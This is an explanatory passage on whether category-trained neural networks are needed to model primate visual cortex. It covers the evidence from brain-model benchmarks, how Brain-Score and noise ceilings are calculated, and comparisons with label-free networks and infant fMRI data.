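# Are Supervised Image Classifiers Needed to Explain Visual Cortex Activity? The Evidence from Brain-Model Benchmarks

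## What is being predicted, and by what kind of network?

Since about 2014, the standard models of how the primate brain recognises objects have been artificial neural networks built to sort photographs into categories. Neuroscientists show the same pictures to a network and to a monkey or a person, record the brain's responses, and measure how well the network's internal activity predicts them. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* that networks able to name objects do rather well on this test, even though their training involves no brain data. But the training does use a human-given category label for each of a million or more pictures, and no animal receives such labels. The question here is whether a good model of visual cortex needs those labels.

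### The ventral stream and two ways to record from it

The part of the brain in question is the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas along the occipital and temporal lobes. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then to V2, V4 and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Each area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and roughly 100 milliseconds after an image reaches the eye, a first wave of activity has spread through much of IT (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012, *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*). Neurons later in the chain respond to larger parts of the scene and to more complicated shapes. A V1 neuron typically responds most strongly to an edge of one orientation at one spot, while many V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an outline. Damage to IT can leave a monkey able to see but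 poor at telling complex objects apart.

Recognition is hard because the same car casts a different pattern on the retina at every distance, angle and level of light. By the time the signal reaches IT, much of this difficulty is gone. DiCarlo and colleagues describe experiments in which a simple weighted sum of the spike counts of a few hundred IT neurons was enough to identify an object, even when its position and size changed. Single neurons are much harder to interpret. A fairly typical one responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures, and those pictures had no obvious feature in common. In 2012 the same reviewers wrote that the field was still poor at predicting how a given IT neuron would respond to a new image. Researchers now compare networks on this prediction task.

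The recordings come in two main forms. In macaques, experimenters insert electrodes and count spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, over some tens of milliseconds after each picture appears. This gives one number per picture for each neuron or recording site. Electrodes measure neural activity directly and with fine timing, but they cover few sites. The dataset that Gokce and Schrimpf use for the two higher areas covers 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT.

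In people, most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks local changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. It measures these changes in small boxes of tissue called voxels. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), each voxel was 3 millimetres on a side and held a very large number of neurons. fMRI covers the whole stream at once in healthy volunteers, but it cannot separate neighbouring neurons or follow the 100-millisecond cascade. The human counterpart of macaque IT probably lies in and around the lateral occipital cortex, though DiCarlo and colleagues say the correspondence is not well established.

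### Convolutional networks and their training

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. They take a grid of pixel values as input. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small template of weights covering a patch of, say, 7 × 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the pixel values by the matching weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the template, such as where a vertical-edge filter lies over a vertical edge. A threshold then sets negative sums to zero. Many layers also pool, keeping only the largest or the average value among neighbouring positions, so that a small shift of the object changes the output little. Some also rescale their outputs to a standard range.

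The result is a stack of maps, one per filter, and the next layer applies the same operations to those maps. Each unit therefore draws on a larger part of the original picture than the units below it, much as neurons do along the ventral stream. The last few layers are usually fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. AlexNet, an early network of this kind that brain researchers still use often, has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. A unit's activation is its value for a given picture, and researchers compare the activations of a whole layer with activity in an area of the brain.

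The network's weights start out random and are set by training. In supervised training, the last layer has one unit per category, and the network converts these units' activations into probabilities. The training procedure scores the network's output for each picture with a loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the pictures, the network classifies most of them correctly. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) notes that these categories are fine-grained, with three kinds of crab and 90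 breeds of dog.

Self-supervised training keeps the layers and the weight adjustments but replaces the label with a target that comes from the images themselves. Konkle and Alvarez, for example, used contrastive learning. Their network receives five versions of each photograph, with different crops and colours, and training makes its outputs for these versions more similar to each other and less similar to its outputs for other recent photographs. Other networks learn to fill in hidden parts of an image or a video. None of this training uses information about what a picture shows or which pictures show the same kind of thing.

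### Comparing a network with a brain

A network has no unit that corresponds to a particular neuron, so a comparison needs some bridge between the two. One option is an encoding model, a fitted formula that turns the activations of a network layer into a predicted response. Suppose that a layer has only two units, A and B, and that an experimenter has recorded one neuron's firing rate for four pictures:

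| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Neuron (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 45 |
| Cat | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Chair | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The experimenter sets the chair aside and looks for weights that reproduce the other three firing rates. Ten times A plus five times B reproduces them exactly. For the chair, the same formula predicts 15 spikes per second, and the neuron fired 18. The network stays fixed, and only the formula's two weights depend on the neural data. The experimenter sets some pictures aside because a real layer may have thousands of units. With that many weights, a formula can match a small set of responses perfectly and still predict the response to a new picture poorly.

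Real studies repeat this for every neuron or voxel and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured responses over many held-out pictures. For example, the fMRI study *Brain hierarchy score* (2021) predicted each voxel's response from 500 units per layer and tested the predictions on 50 new images. Researchers must also decide which layer to compare with which brain area. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues treat that choice as part of the hypothesis. On Brain-Score, their public platform for testing such models, researchers must assign particular layers of a network to V1, V2, V4 and IT before it can receive a score.

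The other common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), uses no fitted formula. It compares which pictures produce similar activity in the brain and in the network. For each pair of pictures, researchers measure how different the patterns of activity are, on a scale where 0 means identical. With the dog, the cat and the car, the differences in some brain area might be 0.2 for dog and cat, 0.8 for cat and car, and 0.9 for dog and car. If a network layer gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 for the same pairs, the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. If the dog and the car are both brown, a network that responds mainly to colour might give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, which lowers the rank correlation to −0.5.

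Three pictures give only three pairs, so these values could easily arise by chance. The 36 pictures that O'Doherty and colleagues used give 630 pairs. RSA is attractive because researchers don't have to work out which voxel or neuron corresponds to which network unit, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain in *Representational geometry* (2013). But plain RSA gives every unit in the layer a fixed weight, whereas an encoding model can select the useful units and ignore the rest. A network can therefore do well on one method and badly on the other.

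Noise limits the scores from both methods. A neuron's spike count varies between showings of the same picture, and no model can predict the random part, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach on those recordings. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a poor model or noisy data. O'Doherty and colleagues found that the response patterns of a lateral object area had a reliability of only 0.03 in two-month-old infants, against 0.96 in adults. No network could have matched the infant data from that area, however well it modeled vision.

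### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that classifiers are necessary to explain visual cortex can be about prediction, development, or what cortex is for. People who argue over it do not always mean the same thing, and a result that settles one version of the claim may be of little help in judging the others.

The claim about prediction is that only networks trained on category labels predict ventral-stream responses well. Here "well" means as well as classifiers do, which can still be some way below the noise ceiling. A single label-free network that matched a classifier's score on the same recordings would refute the claim, even if it resembled a brain in no other way. Two studies report possible counterexamples. *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports that contrastive networks equal or exceed the best supervised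 ones at predicting neurons in several ventral areas, and Konkle and Alvarez found that their own label-free network performed on par with a matched classifier on human fMRI.

A stronger claim is that a visual system could *develop* only with the help of labels or something like them. If this means spoken names, it looks implausible, because supervised networks need many more labels than infants have access to, as Zhuang and colleagues observe. But "something like them" also covers reward, touch, or signals from other brain regions that already distinguish, say, animals from objects. To count against this broader claim, a label-free network has to learn from the kind of input that a young animal gets. ImageNet doesn't provide that, because people collected its photographs category by category, and most of them show one object, close up and near the centre. A network that trains on them without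 labels still benefits from the human choice of what to photograph and what to keep. It therefore matters that Zhuang and colleagues also trained networks on data from real children's visual experience and still obtained brain-like representations.

Infants provide some evidence too. O'Doherty and colleagues scanned awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and had usable data from 101 of them. Activity in the ventral cortex already grouped the pictures by category, even after the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness. Children of that age know no words, so names cannot have produced the grouping. A trained AlexNet matched these patterns better than an untrained one, whether or not its training used labels.

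It is less clear what produced the category structure seen at two months. Two months of looking might be enough, or the cortex might be partly organised for categories from birth, and O'Doherty and colleagues leave this open. If evolution produced some of this structure, then training a network stands for both evolution and childhood, and "realistic input" becomes harder to define. *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (2021) makes a related point about V1, where simple unsupervised models predict response properties that macaques seem to have at birth. The infant scans also don't rule out a role for labels later on. The division between animate and inanimate things was weak at two months and much stronger at nine months and in adults. Some of the change after nine months comes at an age when children are learning names.

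A further claim is that cortex is itself optimised for categorisation, meaning that evolution and learning have shaped the ventral stream to sort objects into kinds. The success of classifiers made this seem natural. Konkle and Alvarez remark that researchers have sometimes taken that success as support for theories in which categories drive the organisation of visual cortex, although those theories did not concern distinctions as fine as those between 90 breeds of dog. They favour the alternative that the visual system learns to tell individual views apart, and that categories emerge from this because things of one kind tend to look alike.

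An equal score does not show which of these two views is right, because it compares only the responses of a trained network with those of a brain, and different objectives can lead to similar responses. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports that units selective for particular categories, such as faces, appeared in networks trained without labels. Face-selective regions in the brain therefore do not prove that categorisation was the goal. By the same reasoning, a label-free network might predict the cortex just as well even if evolution had shaped it strictly for categorisation. Konkle and Alvarez describe their models as "computational existence proofs" of what a system can learn from its input, rather than as direct models of the brain. Evidence about the goal of the ventral stream would have to come from pictures or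 measures on which classifiers and label-free networks make different predictions.

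## Why did classification-trained networks become the standard models?

Until about 2014, good models of the ventral stream covered only its earliest stages. Neuroscientists could predict many V1 responses with filters for edges of a given orientation and width, but neither hand-designed filters nor the learning methods of the time extended well to deeper networks. Fitting a deep network directly to recordings from V4 or IT did not work either, because experimenters could collect responses to perhaps 10,000 pictures at most, far too few for a network with so many free weights. But labelled photographs were available by the million, which suggested choosing a network by how well it recognised objects and only then comparing it with neural recordings.

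### A search through thousands of networks

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 computer-generated pictures. Each picture showed an object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, on an unrelated natural background. The objects varied widely in position, size and orientation.

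The team then ran the same pictures through thousands of small convolutional networks. Each had one to three layers and 57 adjustable parameters, which set properties such as the number of layers, the thresholds, and the range from which the filter weights were randomly drawn. For every network, the team measured how accurately a linear classifier could sort the pictures using the network's outputs, and how well a weighted sum of those outputs predicted each IT site's responses to held-out pictures.

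Yamins and colleagues found that accuracy and IT predictivity correlated at 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen parameters. The correlation rose to 0.78 among 2,043 networks from an automated search for higher accuracy, and was 0.80 among networks from a search that selected directly for IT predictivity. The best networks from the accuracy search predicted IT as well as the best ones from the search that used the neural data, but selecting for IT predictivity was a poorer way to find accurate networks. No single parameter correlated with IT predictivity nearly as strongly as accuracy did.

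Small networks performed poorly on the most variable pictures, so the team assembled a larger, four-layer network called HMO. They chose its design using a separate set of pictures with different objects, categories and backgrounds. On the test pictures, HMO sorted objects as accurately as a classifier applied to the IT recordings. At the median IT site, its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the variance left after allowing for noise), nearly double what the best earlier models predicted. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

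HMO's next-to-top layer predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, against 34.1% for the best comparison model, a model of V2. This is arguably more surprising than the IT result. Yamins and colleagues also tested "ideal observers", hypothetical models with perfect information about what each picture showed. These predicted IT better than chance, though much less well than HMO, and predicted essentially nothing in V4. Category information therefore can't explain the similarity between HMO's middle layers and V4.

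The team built the network without neural data and used the recordings only at the end, to fit the linear weights that connect a layer to each site. Later in 2014, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues reported in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that the top-level features of the latest deep networks also predicted IT neurons better than previous models. One of those networks was AlexNet. Its training uses labels to adjust every filter weight, and this became the usual method.

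### The case against unsupervised models

Of the 2014 papers, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) bears most directly on the role of labels. It compared 37 model representations with fMRI data from the IT cortex of four people and recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys. The stimuli were 96 pictures of isolated objects on a grey background, half of them animate (faces and bodies of people and animals) and half inanimate.

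Their method was RSA, with a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. It takes two pairs of pictures, asks which pair the brain treats as more different, and checks whether the model agrees. The score is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so a τ of 0.24 means agreement in about 62% of such comparisons. For human IT they put the noise ceiling somewhere between 0.26 and 0.48. With only two monkeys, they could not estimate one for the recordings. The main scores were:

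| Representation | Human IT (τ) | Monkey IT (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| HMAX, all stages (no labels) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 27 models with few or no labels, combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| The same models, remixed and reweighted | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (category outputs) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, remixed and reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

AlexNet's layer 7 explained IT better than the 27 other models combined, though the difference was significant only for human IT, not monkey IT. It still fell just below the noise ceiling. The category outputs did worse than the layer beneath them, which fits the ideal-observer result that IT contains a lot of information that a category label leaves out.

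Much of the gap came from the division between animate and inanimate things. In human and monkey IT, the faces of people and various animals formed one group, although they look quite different, and a wide range of inanimate objects formed another. The models with few or no labels mostly lacked these groupings. Category divisions accounted for 40% of the variance in the human IT dissimilarities, but less than 16% in any of those models. AlexNet had some of the structure, but it separated human from animal faces more sharply than IT does, and animate from inanimate things less sharply.

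Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then asked whether AlexNet had the right features in the wrong proportions. They first "remixed" layer 7 by training three linear classifiers on it with 884 other labelled pictures. The classifiers separated animate from inanimate, face from non-face, and body from non-body, and their outputs served as three new features. They then "reweighted" the eight layers and three new features, fitting one weight for each so that the combination matched human IT as closely as possible. They fitted these 11 weights on 88 pictures at a time and tested them on the remaining eight. The combination scored 0.38, which is within the noise ceiling. The same procedure did not improve the 27 other models, so those seem to have lacked the right features.

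This is a success for AlexNet, but the score depends heavily on the distinction between animate and inanimate subjects. By design, about half of all picture pairs in the set contain one of each. The animate/inanimate feature alone, a single number per picture, reached 0.25 for human IT, about the same as all of layer 7. A different mix of pictures could have given a different ranking.

### What the unsupervised models of 2014 were

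The 27 models behind the paper's title can't support the general conclusion often drawn from it, that learning without labels doesn't produce IT-like representations. Sixteen had no training. These included raw pixel colours, silhouettes, several hand-designed edge descriptors from computer vision, and a small convolutional network with random filters. Nine had learned without labels. Five of these were stages or combinations of stages of HMAX, a model that alternates template matching with pooling, and another was VisNet, a four-layer model that links views occurring close together in time. The other two used a small number of labels.

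All the training for these models used 884 pictures, whereas AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million. AlexNet therefore differed from its competitors in having labels, in the number of pictures, in its depth, and in the algorithm that set its weights. Any of these differences could have produced its advantage. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training the same network on the same 1.2 million pictures without them, and the study did not include such a network.

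The study includes a rough comparison at equal numbers of pictures, in which labels did not help. A version of HMAX that used the labels of the 884 pictures to discard uninformative templates scored 0.08 for human IT, while the five unsupervised HMAX entries scored between 0.09 and 0.14. This is weak evidence, since discarding templates is a crude way to use labels, but it suggests that the losing models lacked something besides labels.

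Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte were more cautious than their paper's later reputation suggests. They called a representation categorical only if it separates categories better than any features that could be learned without category labels. They acknowledged that nobody can prove this of IT, because a new unsupervised method could always separate the categories as well. They also proposed training a network to recognise individual objects across different views, without category labels. Contrastive networks, which arrived a few years later, are trained in a similar way to match altered copies of the same photograph.

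### The goal-driven argument

*Eight Open Questions in the Computational Modeling of Higher Sensory Cortex* (Yamins and DiCarlo, 2016) argues that these results are more than a successful curve fit. Recognising objects across changes of position, size and pose is hard, so only a small fraction of possible networks can do it. Fewer still can do it with a stack of simple, local operations, which is how cortex appears to work. If a network that meets both demands also predicts the responses of neurons that were not used to train it, the brain has probably reached a similar solution under similar demands. This approach is known as goal-driven modelling.

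The correlations that Yamins and colleagues found between accuracy and neural predictivity show that the training task matters, at least among their networks. The link weakened among the much more accurate networks that came later. They also optimised for only one task. A network that is good at categorising objects has features that are useful for many other tasks, so the correlations can't show that categorisation in particular is what matters. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks of one architecture trained on many tasks. If a network resembles the ventral stream, V4 should match a later layer than V1 does. This held for most of the tasks, but not for an untrained network or for networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. The right order therefore depends on training and on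 the choice of task, but categorisation is not the only task that produces it.

The architecture clearly contributes too, because the ideal observers, which had perfect category knowledge but no architecture, predicted IT much less well than HMO. Architecture alone isn't sufficient, though, since the randomly chosen networks had the same general design and many predicted IT poorly. The details of the design may matter little, as *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that all the architectures it compares matched human IT equally well after training and fitting. It attributes this to the many layers of local, nonlinear filters they share. A sharper test would use a very different kind of network that recognised objects just as well. The argument implies that such a network should predict IT badly, but neither Yamins and colleagues nor Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had one to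 test.

The claim that these networks were not trained to match the brain needs some qualification. Each IT site had its own set of fitted weights on HMO's 1,250 top-level outputs, which left plenty of room for adjustment. Testing on held-out pictures guards against the crudest form of overfitting. Yamins and colleagues also ran a stricter check, fitting the weights on half the categories and testing on the other half, and the model still reproduced the similarity structure of IT. In the human data, the match depended more on fitting. AlexNet reached the noise ceiling only after its features were remixed and reweighted, and in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* fitting improved the match to human IT by 124%. It seems that training on labels supplied suitable features and the brain data determined how much of each to use.

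Even if every part of the argument holds, it shows only that training on classification is enough to produce IT-like features. Another demanding task might produce them too. Yamins and colleagues went further and suggested that optimisation for recognition had directly shaped the ventral stream. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but classifiers became the standard models mainly because no other model in 2014 predicted IT responses as accurately.

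### Infants do not get a million labels

One objection to training on labels is that no brain develops this way. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*, accept label training as a technical tool for setting a network's weights but call it highly unrealistic as a model of biological learning. A baby awake 12 hours a day would have to hear a label for what it was looking at every 13 seconds to receive 1.2 million labels in its first year. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* makes the same point about a system trained on more than ten million questions and answers about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every second of her life to match that amount of training.

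A few labels may still be useful to children. In *Sparse labels, no problems*, LaTourrette and Waxman showed two-year-olds six examples of a new category. The children learned it equally well whether they heard a name for all six examples or only the first two. They did not learn it when they heard no names, or a name for only the last two. So the objection is mainly about how many labels children hear and at what age.

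The age at which the animate/inanimate division appears is especially important because Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte took the division as a sign that IT reflects more than visual appearance. In the infant scans by O'Doherty and colleagues, the ventral cortex's correlation with this division rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months, and it was 0.66 in adults. The division therefore at least begins to form without knowledge of objects' names.

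The usual defence of training on labels is that it was never meant as a theory of how infants learn. Yamins and colleagues describe IT as the product of evolution and development, which together selected for good recognition. On this view, the labels stand in for the pressure to tell things apart, whatever its source. Their first search fits this view rather well, because it used accuracy only to choose among network designs, not to adjust individual filter weights. The defence is harder to apply to AlexNet, where training on labels adjusted every weight.

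Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte likewise say they were modelling the adult mechanism, not its development. They suggest several everyday signals that might serve in place of labels. Views seen in quick succession usually show the same object. Animate things move in characteristic ways, so motion could help group animals that look nothing alike. Sounds, actions, emotions and other people's words could also help with grouping. They point out that the line between supervised and unsupervised learning blurs once learning draws on all these signals.

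The defence works, but it means giving up the claim that labels are necessary. If labels only stand in for some other pressure, a different training objective might do so just as well, and researchers would have to test that. Yamins and DiCarlo themselves listed the need for large amounts of labelled data as a significant limitation. They suggested replacing category labels with properties such as an object's position, size and pose, which a learner could estimate from motion in natural video.

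## How is a brain-model score calculated?

If category labels only stand in for some other pressure on the visual system, networks trained without labels should be able to predict ventral stream activity as well as networks trained with them. Researchers test this by comparing the networks' scores, which often differ by only a few hundredths. The regression method, the choice of layer, or the way researchers combine several results into one number can also produce differences of that size.

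*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known scoring procedure. It combines how well a network predicts activity in V4, how well it predicts activity in IT, and how closely its mistakes resemble people's. The paper reports scores for 25 networks, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so its results can't show whether labels matter. But researchers still use the V4 and IT recordings it relied on, and many later comparisons of classifiers with label-free networks follow similar steps.

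### From recordings to a neural score

The recordings came from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, in two macaques that each had one electrode array in V4 and two in IT. The monkeys viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures without performing a task. The pictures were the same kind that Yamins and colleagues used in 2014, and showed 64 objects, eight from each of eight categories. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond gap, and the monkeys saw each one about 50 times.

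For every site and picture, Schrimpf and colleagues averaged the firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They chose this window because it contains most of the information about an object's category. The score therefore does not depend on the timing of spikes within the window or on any activity after it.

The same pictures go through the network, and a single layer may produce many thousands of activations for each one. The team used principal components analysis to reduce that number. They showed the network 1,000 other photographs from ImageNet and found the 1,000 weighted sums of units that captured the most variation in the layer's activity. Each of the 2,560 pictures then became a list of 1,000 numbers. The pictures in the test had no influence on the choice of weighted sums.

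Next comes the encoding model. For one recording site, it has the form

*y* = *Xw* + *ε*

where *y* lists the site's responses to the pictures, *X* holds the 1,000 numbers for each picture, *w* is the list of weights to find, and *ε* is noise. Ordinary regression would choose the weights with the smallest squared error on the training pictures. The team found this slow and not robust enough with so many features, so they used partial least squares with 25 components. This method looks for the weighted sum of the 1,000 features that varies most closely with the neural responses. It then looks for a second one that accounts for what the first missed, and so on up to 25. The prediction uses only these 25 sums, which leaves less room for overfitting.

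For held-out pictures, the team compared the predicted responses *y*′ with the measured responses *y* using the Pearson correlation, where ȳ and ȳ′ are the averages over the held-out pictures:

*r* = Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)(*y*′ᵢ − ȳ′) / √[Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)² × Σ(*y*′ᵢ − ȳ′)²]

This gives one correlation per site. The team took the median over all the sites in an area, repeated the procedure with other divisions into training and test pictures, and averaged the medians. They did this for a hand-picked set of layers at different depths and kept the best layer for each area:

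area score = max over layers [ mean over splits ( median over sites of *r* ) ]

These choices are reasonable, but they affect what a score means. A median barely reflects how badly a network predicts the worst sites. Taking the best layer slightly favours networks with many candidate layers, because the team chose the layer by the same score they then reported. CORnet-S, a shallow network with recurrent connections, did not get this advantage, because its designers had already assigned four parts of it to brain areas and the team kept that assignment.

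### The behavioural score

For the third score, 1,472 people did a recognition task online. They saw a picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects, the one in the picture and one of 23 others. The benchmark uses 240 pictures, ten for each of 24 objects. Averaging the answers gives a table of how often people chose correctly for each picture and each alternative object.

To get a network's choices, the team trained a simple classifier on its last layer before the category outputs. The classifier learned from other labelled pictures in the set and gave a probability for each of the 24 objects. If it assigns 0.6 to "dog" and 0.2 to "bear" for a picture of a dog, the network's score for choosing dog over bear is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This method also works for networks trained without labels, because the added classifier supplies the object names.

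The next step corrects for a general tendency to answer "dog". It uses a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false alarm rate)

*Z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The false alarm rate is how often the observer chooses "dog" when the picture shows something else. With a hit rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.10, *d*′ is 0.67 − (−1.28), or about 2. The team then subtracted the average *d*′ for each pair of objects. A network therefore has to have trouble with the same individual pictures of dogs as people do, and it gets no credit for finding dogs harder to tell from bears than from zebras. Because people make mistakes, a network that answered every question correctly would not get a perfect score.

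The final behavioural score is the correlation between the network's table and the human one, adjusted for the reliability of each:

*r* = *r*ₛₜ / √(*r*ₛₛ × *r*ₜₜ)

Here *r*ₛₜ is the raw correlation, *r*ₛₛ is the network's reliability, and *r*ₜₜ is the correlation between two halves of the human data. All the networks produced the same output every time, so *r*ₛₛ was 1. With this correction, a perfect model should reach about 1. But Schrimpf and colleagues compare the published scores with a ceiling of 0.497, so it is unclear whether those scores include the correction.

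### What the average rewards

The original Brain-Score is the plain average of the V4, IT and behavioural scores. Three of the 25 networks illustrate how it works:

| Network | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 (1st) | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| ResNet-101 (3rd) | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 |
| AlexNet (23rd) | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |

DenseNet-169's score is (0.663 + 0.606 + 0.378)/3 = 0.549. It leads AlexNet by 0.061, and behaviour accounts for 73% of that lead, V4 for 18%, and IT for only 9%. ResNet-101 came third even though it predicted IT slightly less well than AlexNet did.

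The three scores have equal weight in the average, but the most variable one largely determines the ranking. Behavioural scores ranged from 0.180 to 0.389 across the 25 networks, while IT scores ranged only from 0.542 to 0.606. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that their average ignores these differences in scale, but they preferred it to averaging ranks, which would treat even a trivial difference as a real one. They also found that behavioural scores correlated with IT scores at 0.86 and with V4 scores at 0.66, and took this as a reason to keep all three.

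The average Brain-Score partly reflects a test of telling object categories apart, which is close to what classifiers train for. A hypothetical label-free network with the V4 and IT scores of DenseNet-169 and the behavioural score of AlexNet would have a Brain-Score of 0.505, below 21 of the 25 classifiers, although none of them predicts IT better. The scores for each area are therefore more informative than the average about whether labels are needed to predict the ventral stream.

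### Dividing by the noise ceiling

The V4 and IT scores in the 2018 average are raw correlations. Schrimpf and colleagues reported noise ceilings separately, 0.892 for V4 and 0.817 for IT, and many later benchmarks divide by such a ceiling. Doing so for DenseNet-169's IT score gives 0.606/0.817 = 0.742, where 1 is a perfect score, although 0.817 is probably the wrong number to divide by.

Suppose the signal, the repeatable part of a site's response, has a variance of 4 across pictures, and the noise that remains after averaging has a variance of 1. Repeating the experiment would give the same signal with new noise. The two sets of averages would correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which is the reliability of the data. A perfect model would predict the signal without adding noise, so its correlation with the recorded averages would be 4/(√4 × √5) ≈ 0.89, the square root of the reliability. *Estimating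 noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) gives a general proof.

Experimenters rarely repeat a whole experiment, so they split the showings of each picture into two halves and correlate the halves. Each half has fewer showings and hence more noise than the full average, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability = 2*r*/(1 + *r*)

If the halves correlate at 0.69, the reliability is 1.38/1.69, or about 0.817. Schrimpf and colleagues describe this quantity and do not mention taking its square root. Taking the square root would raise the ceiling for a correlation to 0.904, and DenseNet-169 would reach 67% of it instead of 74%.

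van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, warn against this mistake. Reliability looks like a correlation, but it is the largest share of variance that a model can explain. Using it as the limit for a correlation makes the ceiling too low and models look better than they are. Their survey of the literature suggests that this is the most common way to interpret such ceilings.

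The choice of convention can move the same result a long way:

| Version of the IT score | DenseNet-169 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation, *r* | 0.606 | 0.589 |
| *r*/0.817 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| *r*/√0.817 | 0.670 | 0.652 |
| (*r*/0.817)² | 0.550 | 0.520 |
| *r*²/0.817 (share of explainable variance) | 0.449 | 0.425 |

None of these versions changes which of two networks scores higher on the same recordings, so the mistake doesn't affect the ranking in a direct comparison between a classifier and a label-free network. It may distort comparisons across papers, because one paper could report 0.67 for a classifier and another 0.74 for a label-free network even if the raw correlations were identical.

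Dividing by ceilings can also change how much each component contributes to a combined score. If the three 2018 scores are raw correlations and each is divided by its published ceiling, behaviour accounts for more than 80% of DenseNet-169's lead over AlexNet, because behaviour has the lowest ceiling.

### How accurate are the ceilings?

Even with the right formula, a ceiling is only an estimate. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines five common ways to calculate one. It derives formulas for how four of them behave and checks the results on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known. It also compares the general patterns with two fMRI datasets and one from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp.

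For responses averaged over *n* showings, the true ceiling for a correlation is

√[ signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance/*n*) ]

where the noise variance is that of a single showing. More showings therefore raise the ceiling. If 0.817 is a typical reliability for the IT sites after 50 showings, the noise in a single showing has about 11 times the variance of the signal. The ceiling would be only about 0.29 for one showing, 0.90 for 50, and 0.95 for 100. With 100 showings, DenseNet-169's raw score would rise from 0.61 to about 0.64 without any change to the network. Raw scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

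Two of the five methods are meant to estimate this ceiling for averaged responses. One is the split-half method with the Spearman–Brown formula and a square root. The other uses the variation in responses to repeated showings of the same picture to estimate how much noise variance remains in the averages, then subtracts it from their total variance. Maier and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly the same results in real data. When the brain's underlying response to a picture stayed the same across showings, both were correct apart from errors due to limited data. These errors can push the estimate up for voxels with a weak signal, because the methods replace negative values with zero but don't correct values that are too high.

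The underlying response may change, however, for example if a picture becomes familiar or an electrode shifts between sessions. Both methods treat this change as noise and put the ceiling too low, by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. The error should be small with 50 showings of each picture, but it could matter for fMRI studies with only a few. Maier and colleagues did not test electrode recordings like those from V4 and IT, so the size of the error there is unknown.

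The other three estimators don't require repeated showings, so researchers often use them when each participant watches a film or hears a story once. One correlates each person's response with the average of everyone else's. Another includes that person in the average, and some researchers have treated the result as an upper limit. The third uses regression to predict one person's response from the others' and extrapolates to an infinite number of people. In simulations where people's brains responded differently to the same material, all three underestimated the true ceiling. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why some papers report models that score above the estimated ceiling.

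For averaged responses, they advise using the method based on variation between showings. If the ceiling might be too low, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to that score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For DenseNet-169's IT score, that range would be 0.61 to 0.67.

### How Brain-Score has changed

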